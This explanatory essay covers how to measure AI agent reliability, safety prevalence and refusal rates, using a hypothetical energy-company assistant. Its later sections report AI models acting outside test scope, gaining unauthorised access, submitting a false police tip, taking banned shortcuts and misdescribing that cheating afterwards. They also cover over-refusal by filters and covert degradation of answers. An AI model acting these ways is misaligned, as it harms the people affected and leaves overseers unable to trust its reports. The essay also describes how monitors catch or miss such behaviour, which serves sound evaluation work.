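An agent can also reach the right state in the wrong way, for example by changing bank details without confirming who is asking. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) proposes measuring the share of required checks that ran before their deadline, though this doesn't show whether the checks were any good. The paper recommends reporting the share by type of requirement, because thousands of routine checks could otherwise hide an identity check that never ran.

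#### Consistency over repeated attempts

An agent may complete a task once and fail the same task the next time. *τ-bench* (2024), a benchmark of simulated customer service, introduced pass^k ("pass hat k"), the chance that all k attempts at a task succeed, averaged across tasks. If an agent succeeds 75% of the time on every task and its attempts are independent, its pass^3 is 0.75³, or 42%. The older measure, pass@k, is the chance that at least one attempt succeeds. For the same agent, pass@3 is 1 − 0.25³, or 98%. Pass@k suits programmers, who can test several versions of a program and keep one that works, but a customer who wants a payment plan usually gets one attempt and can't inspect the database to check the result.

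The 42% depends on every task being equally hard. If the agent instead always succeeded on three-quarters of tasks and always failed on the rest, its average would still be 75%, but its pass^3 would rise from 42% to 75%. The company could then find the kinds of request that always fail and send them to staff. If every task is equally hard, any request may fail, and an automatic check followed by another attempt would be more useful.

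Real agents fall somewhere in between. On 48 tasks of one type in *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a test of multi-stage analysis, GLM-5.3-Flash succeeded at least once in three attempts (pass@3) on 54% of tasks and all three times (pass^3) on 31%. If the tasks were equally hard and the attempts independent, a pass^3 of 31% would imply a pass@3 of about 97%. The observed 54% means that the model almost never solves many of these tasks. Attempts may also fail together for a shared reason, such as an outage in the billing system, and *ReliabilityBench* (2026) cautions that such dependence often makes pass^k differ from the single-attempt success rate raised to the power k.

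Estimating pass^k from a few runs takes some care. With c successes in n runs of a task, the unbiased estimate is the number of ways to choose k runs from the successes, divided by the number of ways to choose k from all the runs:

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

With three successes in four runs, only one of the four possible sets of three contains no failure, so the estimate of pass^3 is 25%. Cubing the observed success rate overestimates pass^3 on average. Here it gives 42%, which is correct if the agent's true rate is 75%, but such an agent will sometimes succeed in all four runs, and those results pull the average up. Over many tasks with that true rate and four runs each, cubing averages 52%, while counting sets of three averages the correct 42%.

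A perfect record over a few runs is also weaker evidence than it looks. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) points out that the usual standard error is zero when every run succeeds, even though the true success rate may be below 100%. By the reasoning behind the rule of three, five successes in five runs are compatible with a true rate as low as 55%. Toloka, a company that sells data and testing services for AI, counts a business task as reliably solved only if all five runs succeed. In June 2026 it found that the best model, Claude Fable 5, met this standard on 57.8% of tasks, though the model would probably fail some of those on a sixth run.

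All these formulas assume that each attempt starts from the same point. The company can't set up one customer's payment plan three times as a test, so it would have to replay a sample of recent requests on a copy of its database and reset the copy after each run.

#### Cost per completed task

Cost per completed task is more useful than cost per attempt, which is easy to read off an invoice. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* defines cost per completed task as total cost divided by the number of successes, where total cost includes failed attempts, recovery and human review.

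Suppose the assistant attempts 1,000 payment plans at 40p each and completes 750. Each of the 250 failures takes £5 of staff time to undo. The total is £400 plus £1,250, or £2.20 per completed plan. A cheaper model costs 20p per attempt and completes 650. Its total is £200 plus £1,750, or £3.00 per completed plan, which is more than a third higher even though each attempt costs half as much.

### When the traffic changes

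Even a well-defined indicator will fall in January, when requests are harder. Suppose the assistant succeeds with 90% of easy requests and 50% of hard ones. In summer, 80% of requests are easy, so overall success is 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 50% = 82%. In January, only 60% are easy, so overall success with the same system is 74%.

A change in the mix of requests can also hide a decline in quality, which is more dangerous because teams rarely investigate a rising success rate. Suppose that in spring the mix returns to 80% easy and 20% hard requests, and a faulty update lowers success to 88% on easy requests and 47% on hard ones. Overall success rises from 74% to about 80%, although the assistant has become worse at both.

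Reporting each slice separately exposes both problems. To keep a single trend line as well, the company can fix a reference mix and apply it to every period's results:

adjusted rate = sum over slices of (reference share × success rate in the slice)

With summer's 80/20 mix as the reference, the adjusted rate stays at 82% in January and falls to about 80% after the faulty update. The company should choose the reference mix in advance, because the size of the fall depends on the mix. The manager who decides how many people answer the phones still needs the unadjusted rate, because customers did fail more often in January.

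The company has to sample each slice separately. A random sample of 400 summer conversations would include only about 80 hard ones, too few to estimate their success rate with a margin of error below 11 percentage points. If staff read 200 hard and 200 easy conversations instead, the margin for hard requests falls to seven points, and the adjusted total is about as precise as before. The company should define slices by the request, not by what the assistant does. If "hard" meant "took more than ten messages", a worse assistant would turn easy requests into hard ones, and the adjustment would hide part of the decline in quality.

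An overall score can also hide a severe problem in a small subset. Vals AI, a testing company, ran Claude Fable 5 on its benchmarks and passed refused questions to an older model. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that counting the refusals as failures lowered the overall score only from 75.14% to 74.92%, but lowered the score on a set of graduate-level science questions from 93% to 56%.

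### Regressions that tests missed

Anthropic has published two detailed accounts of faults that made its products worse for weeks while its tests showed little or nothing. The first is *A postmortem of three recent issues*, from September 2025, and the second covers the Claude Code case from spring 2026. The 2025 postmortem describes three bugs in the systems that run Anthropic's Claude models. One sent some requests to servers set up for much longer inputs. Another occasionally inserted stray characters, such as Thai script in an English answer. The third sometimes made the software that picks each next word discard the most probable choice.

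| Fault | Introduced | Fix or reversal began | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | 5 August 2025 | 4 September | 30 |
| Stray characters in output | 25 August 2025 | 2 September | 8 |
| Most probable word discarded | 25–26 August 2025 | 4 September for one model, 12 September for another | 9–18 |
| Lower default reasoning in Claude Code | 4 March 2026 | 7 April | 34 |
| Earlier reasoning deleted | 26 March 2026 | 10 April | 15 |
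| Instruction to keep answers short | 16 April 2026 | 20 April | 4 |

As in the Claude Code case, user reports were the main signal and at first looked like normal variation. They began in early August 2025, but Anthropic opened an investigation only in late August, about three weeks after the first bug appeared. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic distributed traffic sent many more requests to the wrong servers, and user reports spiked the same day. The engineers did not immediately connect the two.

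The size of the first bug helps explain the delay. It initially affected 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. If those requests failed 20 percentage points more often than usual (an assumed figure), the overall failure rate rose by only 0.16 points, far too little to detect in a sample of a thousand conversations. A comparison between groups of servers would have shown the full 20 points. An operator can make that comparison only if it records which server, model version and prompt produced each reply.

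The share of requests also understated how many people the bug reached. At the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests, but about 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message go to the wrong type of server. Some users were affected repeatedly, because follow-up messages tended to go to the same server as the first.

Anthropic says its evaluations missed the decline because they were noisy and because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, so a final score can look normal when individual steps have gone wrong. It also cites privacy rules, which limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not submitted as feedback and made the faults harder to reproduce.

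In the 2026 case, Anthropic made a different kind of error by misjudging what its users counted as good enough. Before lowering the default amount of reasoning, it had measured the effect and found slightly lower intelligence but much shorter waits. It judged this worthwhile, and users disagreed, so better measurement would not necessarily have helped. Most users kept the new default even after Anthropic made the setting more visible, so keeping it was poor evidence that they were content. Some showed their dissatisfaction in other ways, and Fortune (2026) reported that several heavy users said they had cancelled their subscriptions.

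The bug that deleted earlier reasoning also stopped the system from reusing stored work between requests, which Anthropic believes is why users complained that their usage limits were running out faster. An operator can easily compute the rate of reuse without grading any answers, and a sudden drop would have been a reason to look more closely.

After the 2025 bugs, Anthropic said it would run quality evaluations continuously on its live systems. After the 2026 faults, it promised to have more staff use the same version as customers, to test every change to Claude Code's standing instructions on each model, and to release risky changes gradually. The energy company could copy the first measure by sending 300 questions with known answers through the live assistant every day. Because the questions stay the same, a change in what customers ask can't lower the score. This would probably catch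 a broken tariff search within a day, but it would miss a fault like the deleted reasoning unless some test conversations included a pause of more than an hour.

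## How can safety be measured without counting only what was caught?

Suppose the energy company adds a filter to check every reply before the customer sees it and block any that would disclose another person's account details. The company could easily chart weekly blocks from the filter's logs, but the count would be an unreliable safety indicator because it rises when more people try to get such details, when the filter becomes stricter, and when the filter blocks more harmless replies by mistake.

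The table shows four illustrative weeks of 100,000 conversations each. It assumes that every attempt would succeed if the filter did not stop it.

| Week | Attempts | Attempts blocked | Innocent replies blocked | Total blocks | Disclosures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1,000 | 800 | 99 | 899 | 200 |
| Attempts double | 2,000 | 1,600 | 98 | 1,698 | 400 |
| Stricter filter | 1,000 | 900 | 891 | 1,791 | 100 |
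| Faulty update to the filter | 1,000 | 800 | 990 | 1,790 | 200 |

In each of the last three weeks, the company sees about twice as many blocks as usual, but disclosures double in the first week, halve in the second and stay the same in the third. If the filter crashed, blocks would fall to zero even in a week with 1,000 disclosures. The block count can't show how much harm gets through, but it is still worth keeping because a sudden drop probably means the filter has stopped working.

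### Prevalence and its precedents

Staff can instead estimate the prevalence of harmful outputs, which is the harmful share of all replies customers receive, whether or not a filter flagged them. To do this, they label a random sample of all traffic and sample more where a failure is rare. If each conversation had one reply, prevalence in the four weeks would be 0.2%, 0.4%, 0.1% and 0.2%.

Prevalence measures how much harm reaches people, so it doubles in the second week even though the filter works as well as before. To judge how well the filter handles what people ask of the system, the company should also divide disclosures by attempts, which gives 20% in both of the first two weeks.

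Online platforms can report how often people view prohibited content, not only how many posts they delete. In April 2021 YouTube introduced the violative view rate, the share of views that go to videos that break its rules. YouTube estimates it from a sample that reviewers check, and the first published figure, for the last quarter of 2020, was 16 to 18 views in every 10,000. A video that YouTube deletes after a million views adds far more to this rate than one it deletes after ten, whereas a count of deletions treats them equally. Meta's prevalence measure for Facebook likewise divides estimated views of prohibited content by all views.

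These measures have weaknesses that would remain if an AI operator adopted them. The platform writes the rules and labels the sample, so outsiders can't easily check the result, and a change in the rules can change the rate. Prevalence is an average, so it doesn't show whether many people each saw one bad video or a few people saw hundreds. For the rarest kinds of content, sampling may give only an upper limit. Meta has at times reported that terrorist content made up no more than 5 in 10,000 views, which could still be a very large number of views on a service of that size.

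Randomly sampling chatbot conversations also raises a privacy problem, because most conversations are private and most of the people sampled did nothing wrong. The energy company could limit the intrusion by removing names and account numbers before staff read anything, though some customers will still be recognisable from what they describe.

### Severity and exposure

Plain prevalence treats a rude reply and a missed gas leak as equally harmful. An operator can instead give each harmful output a severity weight and multiply it by exposure, the number of people the output affects:

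weighted prevalence = sum of (severity × exposure) over harmful outputs / number of outputs

Exposure is usually one person for a support chat, but if the assistant also drafts the public page about power cuts, one wrong sentence may reach 20,000 people.

The difficulty is choosing the severity weights. Suppose the assistant sends 2,000 rude replies and mishandles 100 gas reports in one week, then sends 1,000 rude replies and mishandles 120 gas reports in the next. The number of harmful outputs falls by 47%, but if a mishandled gas report counts as 200 rude replies, the weighted total rises by 14%, from 22,000 to 25,000. The total rises for any weight above 50, so anyone who thinks a mishandled gas report is more than 50 times as bad as a rude reply should conclude that safety got worse.

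No measurement can determine how much weight each severity level should get. The company should publish the counts at each level next to any weighted total, and check whether different weights would change its conclusion. It should also revise the weights when the system gains new capabilities. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports a warning from the UK's AI Security Institute that the consequences of cheating could grow even if the rate stays constant, because more capable models could do more damage.

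### Four quantities in a gas leak

Safety failures also happen when nobody is attacking the system. When a customer writes that her kitchen smells of gas, a reply is harmful if it doesn't tell her to leave the building and call the emergency number. The first of the four quantities below therefore has to include dangerous situations as well as attempted misuse.

| Quantity | Illustrative week | How the company finds out |
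|---|---|---|
| Attempted misuse or dangerous situations | 500 customers report a possible leak | Searches for gas-related words, plus a random sample of the rest |
| Harmful output | 100 of them do not get the emergency instruction | Staff check the replies |
| Harm that followed | Six have a real leak and wait hours to call, and one goes to hospital | Follow-up calls and emergency records |
| Time until the operator noticed | One day for 90 cases, three weeks for one, never for nine | Dates in the incident log |

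The 90 failures are those that the company's classifier flags and staff read the next morning. The company learns of one more when the hospital patient complains.

One of these quantities can change while another stays the same. If a cold spell doubles the number of gas reports, the company should expect 200 failures instead of 100, even if the assistant hasn't changed. If the company repairs the assistant, failures will fall, but injuries may be too rare for their number to change visibly. If each failure has a 1% chance of leading to a hospital visit, more than a third of weeks with 100 failures would have no hospital visits. The company should investigate every injury, but a month without one is poor evidence that the assistant is safe.

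Noticing a failure sooner can prevent harm, even though the failure has already happened. The company needs a different detection time target for each kind of event, since noticing a rude reply the next morning is soon enough, but that would be far too late for a gas leak. For gas leaks, it could run the classifier during the conversation and display the emergency number whenever the classifier flags a message. At the error rates used earlier, about 1,000 customers a week would see the number unnecessarily, which is a minor inconvenience. These false alarms would be much more disruptive if each one ended the conversation.

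### Signs of distress in ChatGPT conversations

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates how common three kinds of sensitive conversation are. It also compares an updated GPT-5 with the version released on 15 August 2025, in live traffic and on more than 1,000 deliberately difficult test conversations of each kind. The last column of the table is calculated from the compliance scores on those tests.

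| Area | Weekly users | Messages | Fall in undesired responses, live traffic | Fall in undesired responses, hard tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 65% | 89% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 0.15% | 0.05% | 65% | 61% |
| Emotional reliance | 0.15% | 0.03% | about 80% | 94% |

ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, so 0.15% of them is over a million people (TechBriefly, *OpenAI reveals over 1 million users discuss suicide with ChatGPT weekly*, 2025). An event that is very rare as a share of traffic can still affect a large number of people.

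The percentages depend on how each category is defined. For suicide, the figure for users covers conversations with "explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent". The figure for messages also includes implicit indicators and suicidal thoughts without a plan, so dividing it by the figure for users would not give the number of such messages per person. Emotional reliance means signs of an exclusive attachment to the model at the expense of relationships, well-being or obligations. The three categories overlap, so adding them would count some people twice.

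OpenAI warns that small differences in method can have a large effect on numbers this low. Its detection system has to allow some false alarms to catch a useful share of real cases. If such a system wrongly flagged one user in a thousand, those mistakes would account for two-thirds of a measured rate of 0.15%. OpenAI does not give its system's error rates or say whether it corrected the estimates for them. The figure of one million is therefore rough and could be too high or too low.

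These prevalence figures measure how many people may need help, the first of the four quantities. For harmful output, OpenAI gives only relative reductions. A 65% reduction would leave 3.5% of replies in these conversations undesired if the rate before the update was 10%, or 0.35% if it was 1%. Without the starting rate, nobody outside the company can estimate how many people received a bad reply. OpenAI also doesn't estimate how many people came to harm afterwards, which would be far harder to establish.

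OpenAI counts any response that does not fully comply with its guidelines as undesired, so the reductions may combine minor lapses with dangerous advice. Clinicians who rated responses agreed 71–77% of the time on whether a response was desirable, so many individual ratings could be disputed, even if most experts would recognise the worst responses.

Both the live and test results indicate that the update helped, but the tests were not designed to estimate live failure rates. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* explains that the company built the newer tests around cases its existing models handled badly. Choosing cases this way can exaggerate the improvement, as with the conversations that users had flagged for factual errors. On the psychosis and mania test, the earlier GPT-5 complied with the guidelines 27% of the time, compared with 92% for the update.

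Steven Adler, a former product safety lead at OpenAI, objected in the *New York Times* the day after publication that the company had not compared its estimate with previous months. One estimate can't show whether the problem is growing. OpenAI cautions that later figures may not be comparable because its definitions and tools will change. It has promised to test future models for emotional reliance and for mental health emergencies other than suicide, but scores on hard test cases will not update the prevalence estimates. An operator that wants a trend has to restate its old figures whenever the method changes, as it would after replacing a judge model.

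### Unauthorised actions and cheating by agents

An agent can do harm without writing anything harmful. If the energy company's agent closes an account when the customer asked only for a final bill, the transcript may still be polite. A safety measure for agents should therefore count unauthorised actions, meaning those that the customer or the company did not permit.

The choice of denominator greatly affects such rates. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) discusses a test in which AISI asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. In 9 of 43 runs (21%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 11% to 35%), the model acted outside the test's intended scope in ways that affected real people and organisations. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of Anthropic's documentation for the earlier Claude Mythos Preview, reports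 that monitoring found the model circumventing restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of completions. A completion is a single model response, and an agent may produce hundreds in one task.

The two figures come from different models and settings. AISI's test allowed internet access, and the model ran without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general-release models. But part of the gap comes from counting completions rather than tasks. An agent that broke a restriction in 0.01% of completions, independently each time, would do so in about 2% of tasks that took 200 completions, and customers care about the rate per task.

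In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, AISI defines cheating as going outside the scope of a task or doing something the rules explicitly prohibit. A monitoring model reads each agent's full sequence of reasoning and actions and labels any cheating. AISI revised the monitor several times to reduce false alarms, then estimated how much it missed by running it on examples of cheating that people had already identified. Because the monitor may miss some cases, AISI treats the measured cheating rates as lower bounds. The estimated miss rate is also uncertain, since the examples people found may be easier to spot than the ones they overlooked.

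When NIST analyzed cheating in agent tests, people confirmed every successful case it reported. This protects against false alarms but not missed cases, so NIST describes the figures as detections by its current tool. Operators should label their own charts of agent misconduct the same way, because a better monitor can raise the count even when the agent's behavior hasn't changed.

Asking an agent about its behavior is not a substitute for monitoring it. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that all five models in AISI's cyber tests took banned shortcuts. When AISI asked them about it afterwards, they described this as wrong less than half the time.

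Cheating rates can still help a company choose a model. Suppose the energy company runs two models through the same 25 test scenarios, and one cheats in 1% of runs and the other in 50%. A difference that large, which a block count can't show, is a good reason to prefer the first model.

Such rates do not predict how often an agent will cheat when handling energy bills, where the opportunities and rules are different. The average also doesn't show whether the cheating is concentrated in a few scenarios or spread across many. If every scenario had the same number of runs, a model that always cheated in one scenario and never in the other 24 would score 4%, and so would a model that cheated in 4% of its runs in every scenario. The company could avoid the first model's weakness by keeping it away from one kind of task, but it would have to supervise the second on every task. It therefore needs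 results for each scenario, and then a count from its own logs of how often its agent breaks its rules.

### Detection delay

On 18 July 2026, during an automated test inside Anthropic, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about a real unsolved murder through a Philadelphia police website. ABC News' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police did not know about the tip until Anthropic told them on 7 October. The police then found it in their records, marked as spam and never forwarded.

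Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) adds that Anthropic found the tip in its own test logs on 28 September. The company therefore took 72 days to notice the tip and another nine to tell the police, who called the overall delay "unacceptable". Better monitoring could shorten the first period, while the second depends on who investigates an incident and who has authority to contact the people affected.

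Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes this case and others in which Claude ran commands on an outside server, reached restricted data or worked around limits on a tool. The company judges that the cases had minimal real-world impact. For the police tip, that was partly luck, because a spam filter stopped it, not Anthropic's monitoring. An incident log should record how bad an event could plausibly have been as well as how bad it was, or operators will learn little from near misses.

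The test's instructions also had a gap. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic* (2026), a news article on the case, quotes Anthropic as saying that the instructions barred Claude from logging in, making purchases or submitting anything destructive, but "did not rule out form submissions". A monitor that checked only for breaches of these prohibitions could have let the false tip through. The energy company would do better to list the actions its agent may take and count all others as unauthorised, though it will then have to review some harmless actions that nobody thought to permit.

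Detection can also be delayed when a search leaves out relevant records. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude gained unauthorised access to outside systems during tests. The company found three by searching about 141,000 transcripts, but the search missed a set of transcripts in which the model also had internet access. It found that set in August, while gathering material for METR, an independent evaluator. The set contained the fourth incident, which had happened roughly seven months earlier, in January.

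Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first stage looked for signs of internet access and passed 9.2 million to Claude for review. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity. This is reassuring, but four known cases are too few to test the method well. By the reasoning used earlier for agents that succeed in every run, a search that catches only about 47% of such incidents could still have found all four. The share could be even lower if the known cases were easier to find than the rest.

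An average delay is misleading on its own because it leaves out every incident that nobody has noticed. In the gas example, the median delay among the 91 noticed failures is one day, and it would still be one day if the classifier deteriorated and caught only 50 of the 100. The average can also rise for a good reason, when an operator searches its old logs thoroughly and finds incidents from months ago.

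A better measure is the share of all failures that the company noticed within a target time, grouped by the week they happened. That share is 90% before the classifier deteriorates and 50% after. The denominator has to include an estimate of missed failures, so the company still needs to sample. Its earlier sample of unflagged conversations showed only that the weekly total was between 90 and about 189, which means the company noticed at least 48% within a day.

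The company can test the process more directly by adding invented gas reports with faulty replies to the conversations it monitors, without telling the staff on duty. If it adds 20 and staff find 14 within an hour, it has a rough measure of speed and coverage before a customer depends on either. The invented reports need a hidden label to keep them out of the prevalence figures, and some should describe the smell without using the word "gas".

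## What does a refusal rate reveal?

The energy company could bring harmful replies close to zero by having the assistant decline anything that looks risky. Its safety indicators would improve, but customers with a debt or a faulty boiler would get less help. Operators therefore track refusals too. The easiest measure to compute is the refusal rate, the share of all requests that the system declines, but the rate alone doesn't show whether the system declined the right requests.

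Suppose customers send 100,000 requests in a week, and the assistant should decline 1,000 of them, such as attempts to read a neighbour's account. The company compares two versions of the assistant (the figures are illustrative):

| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests declined, out of 1,000 | 900 | 500 |
| Legitimate requests declined, out of 99,000 | 990 | 1,390 |
| Refusal rate | 1.89% | 1.89% |
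| Missed refusals | 10% | 50% |
| False refusals | 1.0% | 1.4% |

The missed-refusal rate is the share of requests the system should decline that it answers instead. The false-refusal rate is the share of legitimate requests that it declines. Version B is worse on both measures, but the two versions have the same overall refusal rate.

An operator has to report both false and missed refusals because it can eliminate false refusals by answering everything, or missed refusals by declining everything. *The Unhelpful-but-Safe Failure*, a May 2026 blog post on tianpan.co, argues that teams that don't measure usefulness drift towards more refusals, since each one removes some risk and has no visible downside.

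False refusals are easier to measure than missed refusals. Staff can read a few hundred of the 1,890 declined requests, and in both versions more than half will be legitimate. Version A's 100 missed refusals are scattered among 98,110 answered requests, so finding them takes the same stratified sampling as finding the mishandled gas leaks. Missed refusals are also only part of the prevalence of harm, because a legitimate question can get a harmful answer.

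### Refusals that do not look like refusals

Software can easily count replies that contain "I can't help with that". Customers can be left without help in at least five other ways, most of which a search for stock phrases will miss:

| Form | Example | What the log shows |
|---|---|---|
| Outright refusal | "I can't help with that" | A stock phrase |
| Partial answer | The assistant explains disconnection in general but not how to stop one | An ordinary reply |
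| Evasive answer | It writes four paragraphs about payment plans without saying whether the customer qualifies | An ordinary reply |
| Switch to a weaker model | A less capable model answers | A different model name, if the company records it |
| Block by an outside filter | The customer sees an error message | A filter event or error code |
| Needless handover | A simple meter reading goes to staff | A routine transfer |

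The assistant may also decline because it doesn't know the answer. These refusals need a separate label, since the remedy is better information or better calibration, not a looser policy.

A partial answer can withhold too much or disclose too much. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes a test in which the model declined to name an injection dose but then gave specific details about making an injection safer. Anthropic's graders marked many such replies as harmful because of the procedural detail, even when they discouraged drug use. A search for refusal phrases would have counted such a reply as a refusal.

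Switching between models is harder to spot. Anthropic's Fable models run behind safety filters, and when a filter fires, a less capable Claude model can answer instead. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, the testing firm Artificial Analysis found that Claude Fable 5 fell back to an older model on roughly 8% of the tasks in the firm's index, mostly science questions. The firm kept the substitute answers in its results, so the published score reflects the performance of both models.

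A filter can therefore lower a model's measured quality. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model behind different filters. In *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, paddo (2026) reports that the stricter cybersecurity filter lowered Fable 5.1's score on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, by 5.1 points on tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. A team that saw only the score might have blamed the model. The fallback model is also not always safer. In Anthropic's own attack tests, paddo notes, every successful attack ran on the fallback model.

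An operator that buys access to a model may not know that the model has refused a request. In June 2026 Anthropic disclosed a plan to subtly degrade Fable 5's answers to prompts that seemed aimed at developing rival language models. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* describes the outcry that followed. Customers could not count such refusals, because the only evidence would be an answer somewhat worse than the model could have given.

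### Drawing the line

Whether a refusal is false depends on what the operator's written policy allows. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked because it could not yet reliably separate dangerous requests from ordinary ones. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the filter covers clearly harmful requests, dual-use requests (those with both beneficial and harmful applications) and a safety margin of requests that are very likely benign. A vaccine researcher whose virology question falls in the dual-use group has a legitimate need, but the refusal is correct under the policy.

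Anthropic's use of "false positive" varies. In August it applied the term to low-risk requests that fall inside the safety margin. The September system card defines false positives as uses that the filter "is not intended to block", which could exclude benign requests that Anthropic blocks on purpose. An operator that adopted this narrower definition could widen its margin, turn away more legitimate users and report no increase in false refusals.

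A policy change can also turn correct refusals into false ones. Fable 5.1's filter lets users search source code for security flaws, which mostly helps defenders, but still blocks the same search in compiled programs, which more often helps attackers. If the filter blocked a source code search now, that would be an error, but under a stricter policy it would have been correct.

Even with a written policy, people will read some requests differently. Suppose a customer asks how to turn the gas back on after an engineer has shut it off. One reader may see a household that wants its heating back after a repair, and another may see somebody about to fill a kitchen with gas. If 200 of the 1,000 requests that Version A should decline are borderline in this way, and it declines 150 of them, its results depend on the reader:

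| | Strict reader | Lenient reader |
|---|---|---|
| Requests that deserve a refusal | 1,000 | 800 |
| Missed refusals | 100 (10%) | 50 (6.3%) |
| False refusals | 990 (1.0%) | 1,140 (1.1%) |

The assistant behaved identically in both columns. The company can narrow the gap by adding worked examples to its policy, and it should publish the range that remains.

### Scoring the answer instead of the refusal

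OpenAI has tried to move away from a binary choice between answering and refusing. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) shows why, using two requests to OpenAI o3 for the same technical details about igniting fireworks material from a distance. The model answered the neutrally worded request in full but refused the slightly more suspicious-sounding one. It had learned to judge the user's intent from the request, but wording can disguise that intent.

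Their alternative trains the model to judge its own answer. It can answer directly, give general guidance without the dangerous specifics (a "safe completion"), or refuse and suggest something else. During training, one grading model scores the reply's helpfulness and another its safety, both from 0 to 1, and the reward is the product:

reward = helpfulness × safety

Suppose a full set of ignition instructions scores 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, for a reward of 0. A bare refusal might score 0.1 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, for a reward of 0.1. A reply that explains the safety standards and suggests what to ask a licensed supplier might score 0.6 and 1, for a reward of 0.6. The model therefore earns more reward by giving as much help as the policy permits.

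Yuan and colleagues graded four replies to each of about 9,000 safety-related prompts from live ChatGPT traffic. They marked each reply safe or unsafe and scored the safe ones for helpfulness, from 1 (no value, such as a bare refusal) to 4 (a full answer). GPT-5 Thinking, which was trained on safe completions, was safer than o3 by nine percentage points on dual-use prompts and ten on malicious ones, and its safe replies were more helpful.

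Those two models differ in many other ways, so a controlled experiment with two versions of a smaller model, which differed only in their safety training, is better evidence about the training method. The version trained on safe completions was safer on dual-use prompts, and on malicious prompts it scored more than one point higher than the other version on the four-point helpfulness scale. In blind comparisons on prompts about illicit behaviour, outside reviewers found its reply more helpful 53% of the time and the other version's 30%; the rest were ties. They rated 90% of its replies safe, compared with 87% of the other version's.

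An operator could apply this scoring to live traffic, but the helpfulness average leaves out unsafe replies, so it can fall when an assistant improves. In a sample of 80 easy requests and 20 hard ones, an old assistant might answer every easy request perfectly and every hard one unsafely. Its average would cover only the easy requests and come to 4.0. A better assistant that answers the easy requests equally well and gives the hard ones safe, partly useful replies worth 3 points each would average 3.8. Yuan and colleagues report benign, dual-use and malicious prompts separately, which reduces this distortion without removing it. Dividing the number of replies that are both safe and useful (3 points or more) by the total number of requests avoids it, giving 80% for the old assistant and 100% for the better one.

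OpenAI's evidence has other limits. OpenAI concedes that intent is subjective, as in the prompt "exploit this buffer overflow", and that its classifier tended to label ambiguous prompts as malicious. Models did most of the grading. OpenAI deliberately did not show its policy to the human reviewers, so their ratings measure public opinion about safety more than compliance with that policy. In the controlled experiment, the new method did slightly worse on malicious prompts about illicit behaviour, though OpenAI believes the extra failures were probably less severe.

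### From test prompts to live traffic

Researchers first measured false refusals with prompts that look dangerous but are not. For the energy company, one might be "How do I kill the pilot light on my boiler?" XSTest (2023) was a small handwritten set of such prompts. OR-Bench (2024) tested 32 models on 80,000 prompts and found that models with similar scores on ordinary safety tests differed widely in how often they refused harmless requests, according to tianpan.co.

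By 2026 the leading models rarely failed tests of this sort. Anthropic's September system card covers 16 policy areas in seven languages. It reports both kinds of error, with and without the system prompt, the standing instructions the model gets on Anthropic's consumer site, claude.ai. The missed-refusal columns below show 100% minus Anthropic's "harmless response rate".

| Model | False refusals, no instructions | False refusals, claude.ai | Missed refusals, no instructions | Missed refusals, claude.ai |
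|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0% | 0.34% | 5.33% | 0.47% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.09% | 0.47% | 3.66% | 1.46% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.59% | 1.54% | 3.33% | 0.80% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.01% | 0.59% | 3.06% | 0.46% |

With no instructions, Fable 5.1 has the fewest false refusals and the most missed refusals. The claude.ai instructions remove about nine-tenths of its missed refusals but add a few false ones. If these rates held for the energy company's 100,000 requests, the instructions would prevent about 49 harmful answers and cause the model to wrongly refuse about 337 customers, or roughly seven customers for each harmful answer prevented. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how bad the harmful answers are.

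These rates would not apply to energy customers, though, because the test includes only legitimate requests on sensitive subjects, which most energy customers don't ask about. The rates in the table also can't be compared with the 0.02% that Anthropic reported for Claude Sonnet 4.5, because Anthropic updates the tests between releases.

The largest omission from these tests is the filters that Anthropic released with the model. In June 2026 Anthropic reported "very low rates of over-refusal" for Fable 5, but those filters turned away nearly every biology question. *It blocked us at 'hello'*, a news report from the same month, quotes a user whose sessions switched to the weaker model at the first message, including one where the only message was "hello!" A test set of suspicious-looking prompts would not have revealed that fault, because "hello!" does not look suspicious.

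Filters therefore need to be tested on live traffic. Anthropic says its August update cut biology-related switches by about 85%. Either a more accurate filter or a laxer one could produce that drop, just as either could lower a count of blocks. The drop is an improvement only if, as Anthropic says, the new filter still generally catches harmful and dual-use research requests.

For cybersecurity, Anthropic sampled live traffic from two earlier Claude models and had a language model pick out the purely defensive sessions. Fable 5.1's filter blocked significantly fewer of these than Fable 5's, but more than the filters on Opus 5 and Sonnet 5. Sonnet 5's lower rate of false refusals had a downside, because in a related test its filter missed some of the searches of compiled programs that it was meant to block. The sample has an advantage over invented prompts because it consists of real work,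 but it can be unrepresentative because it leaves out security staff who stopped using Claude after earlier refusals.

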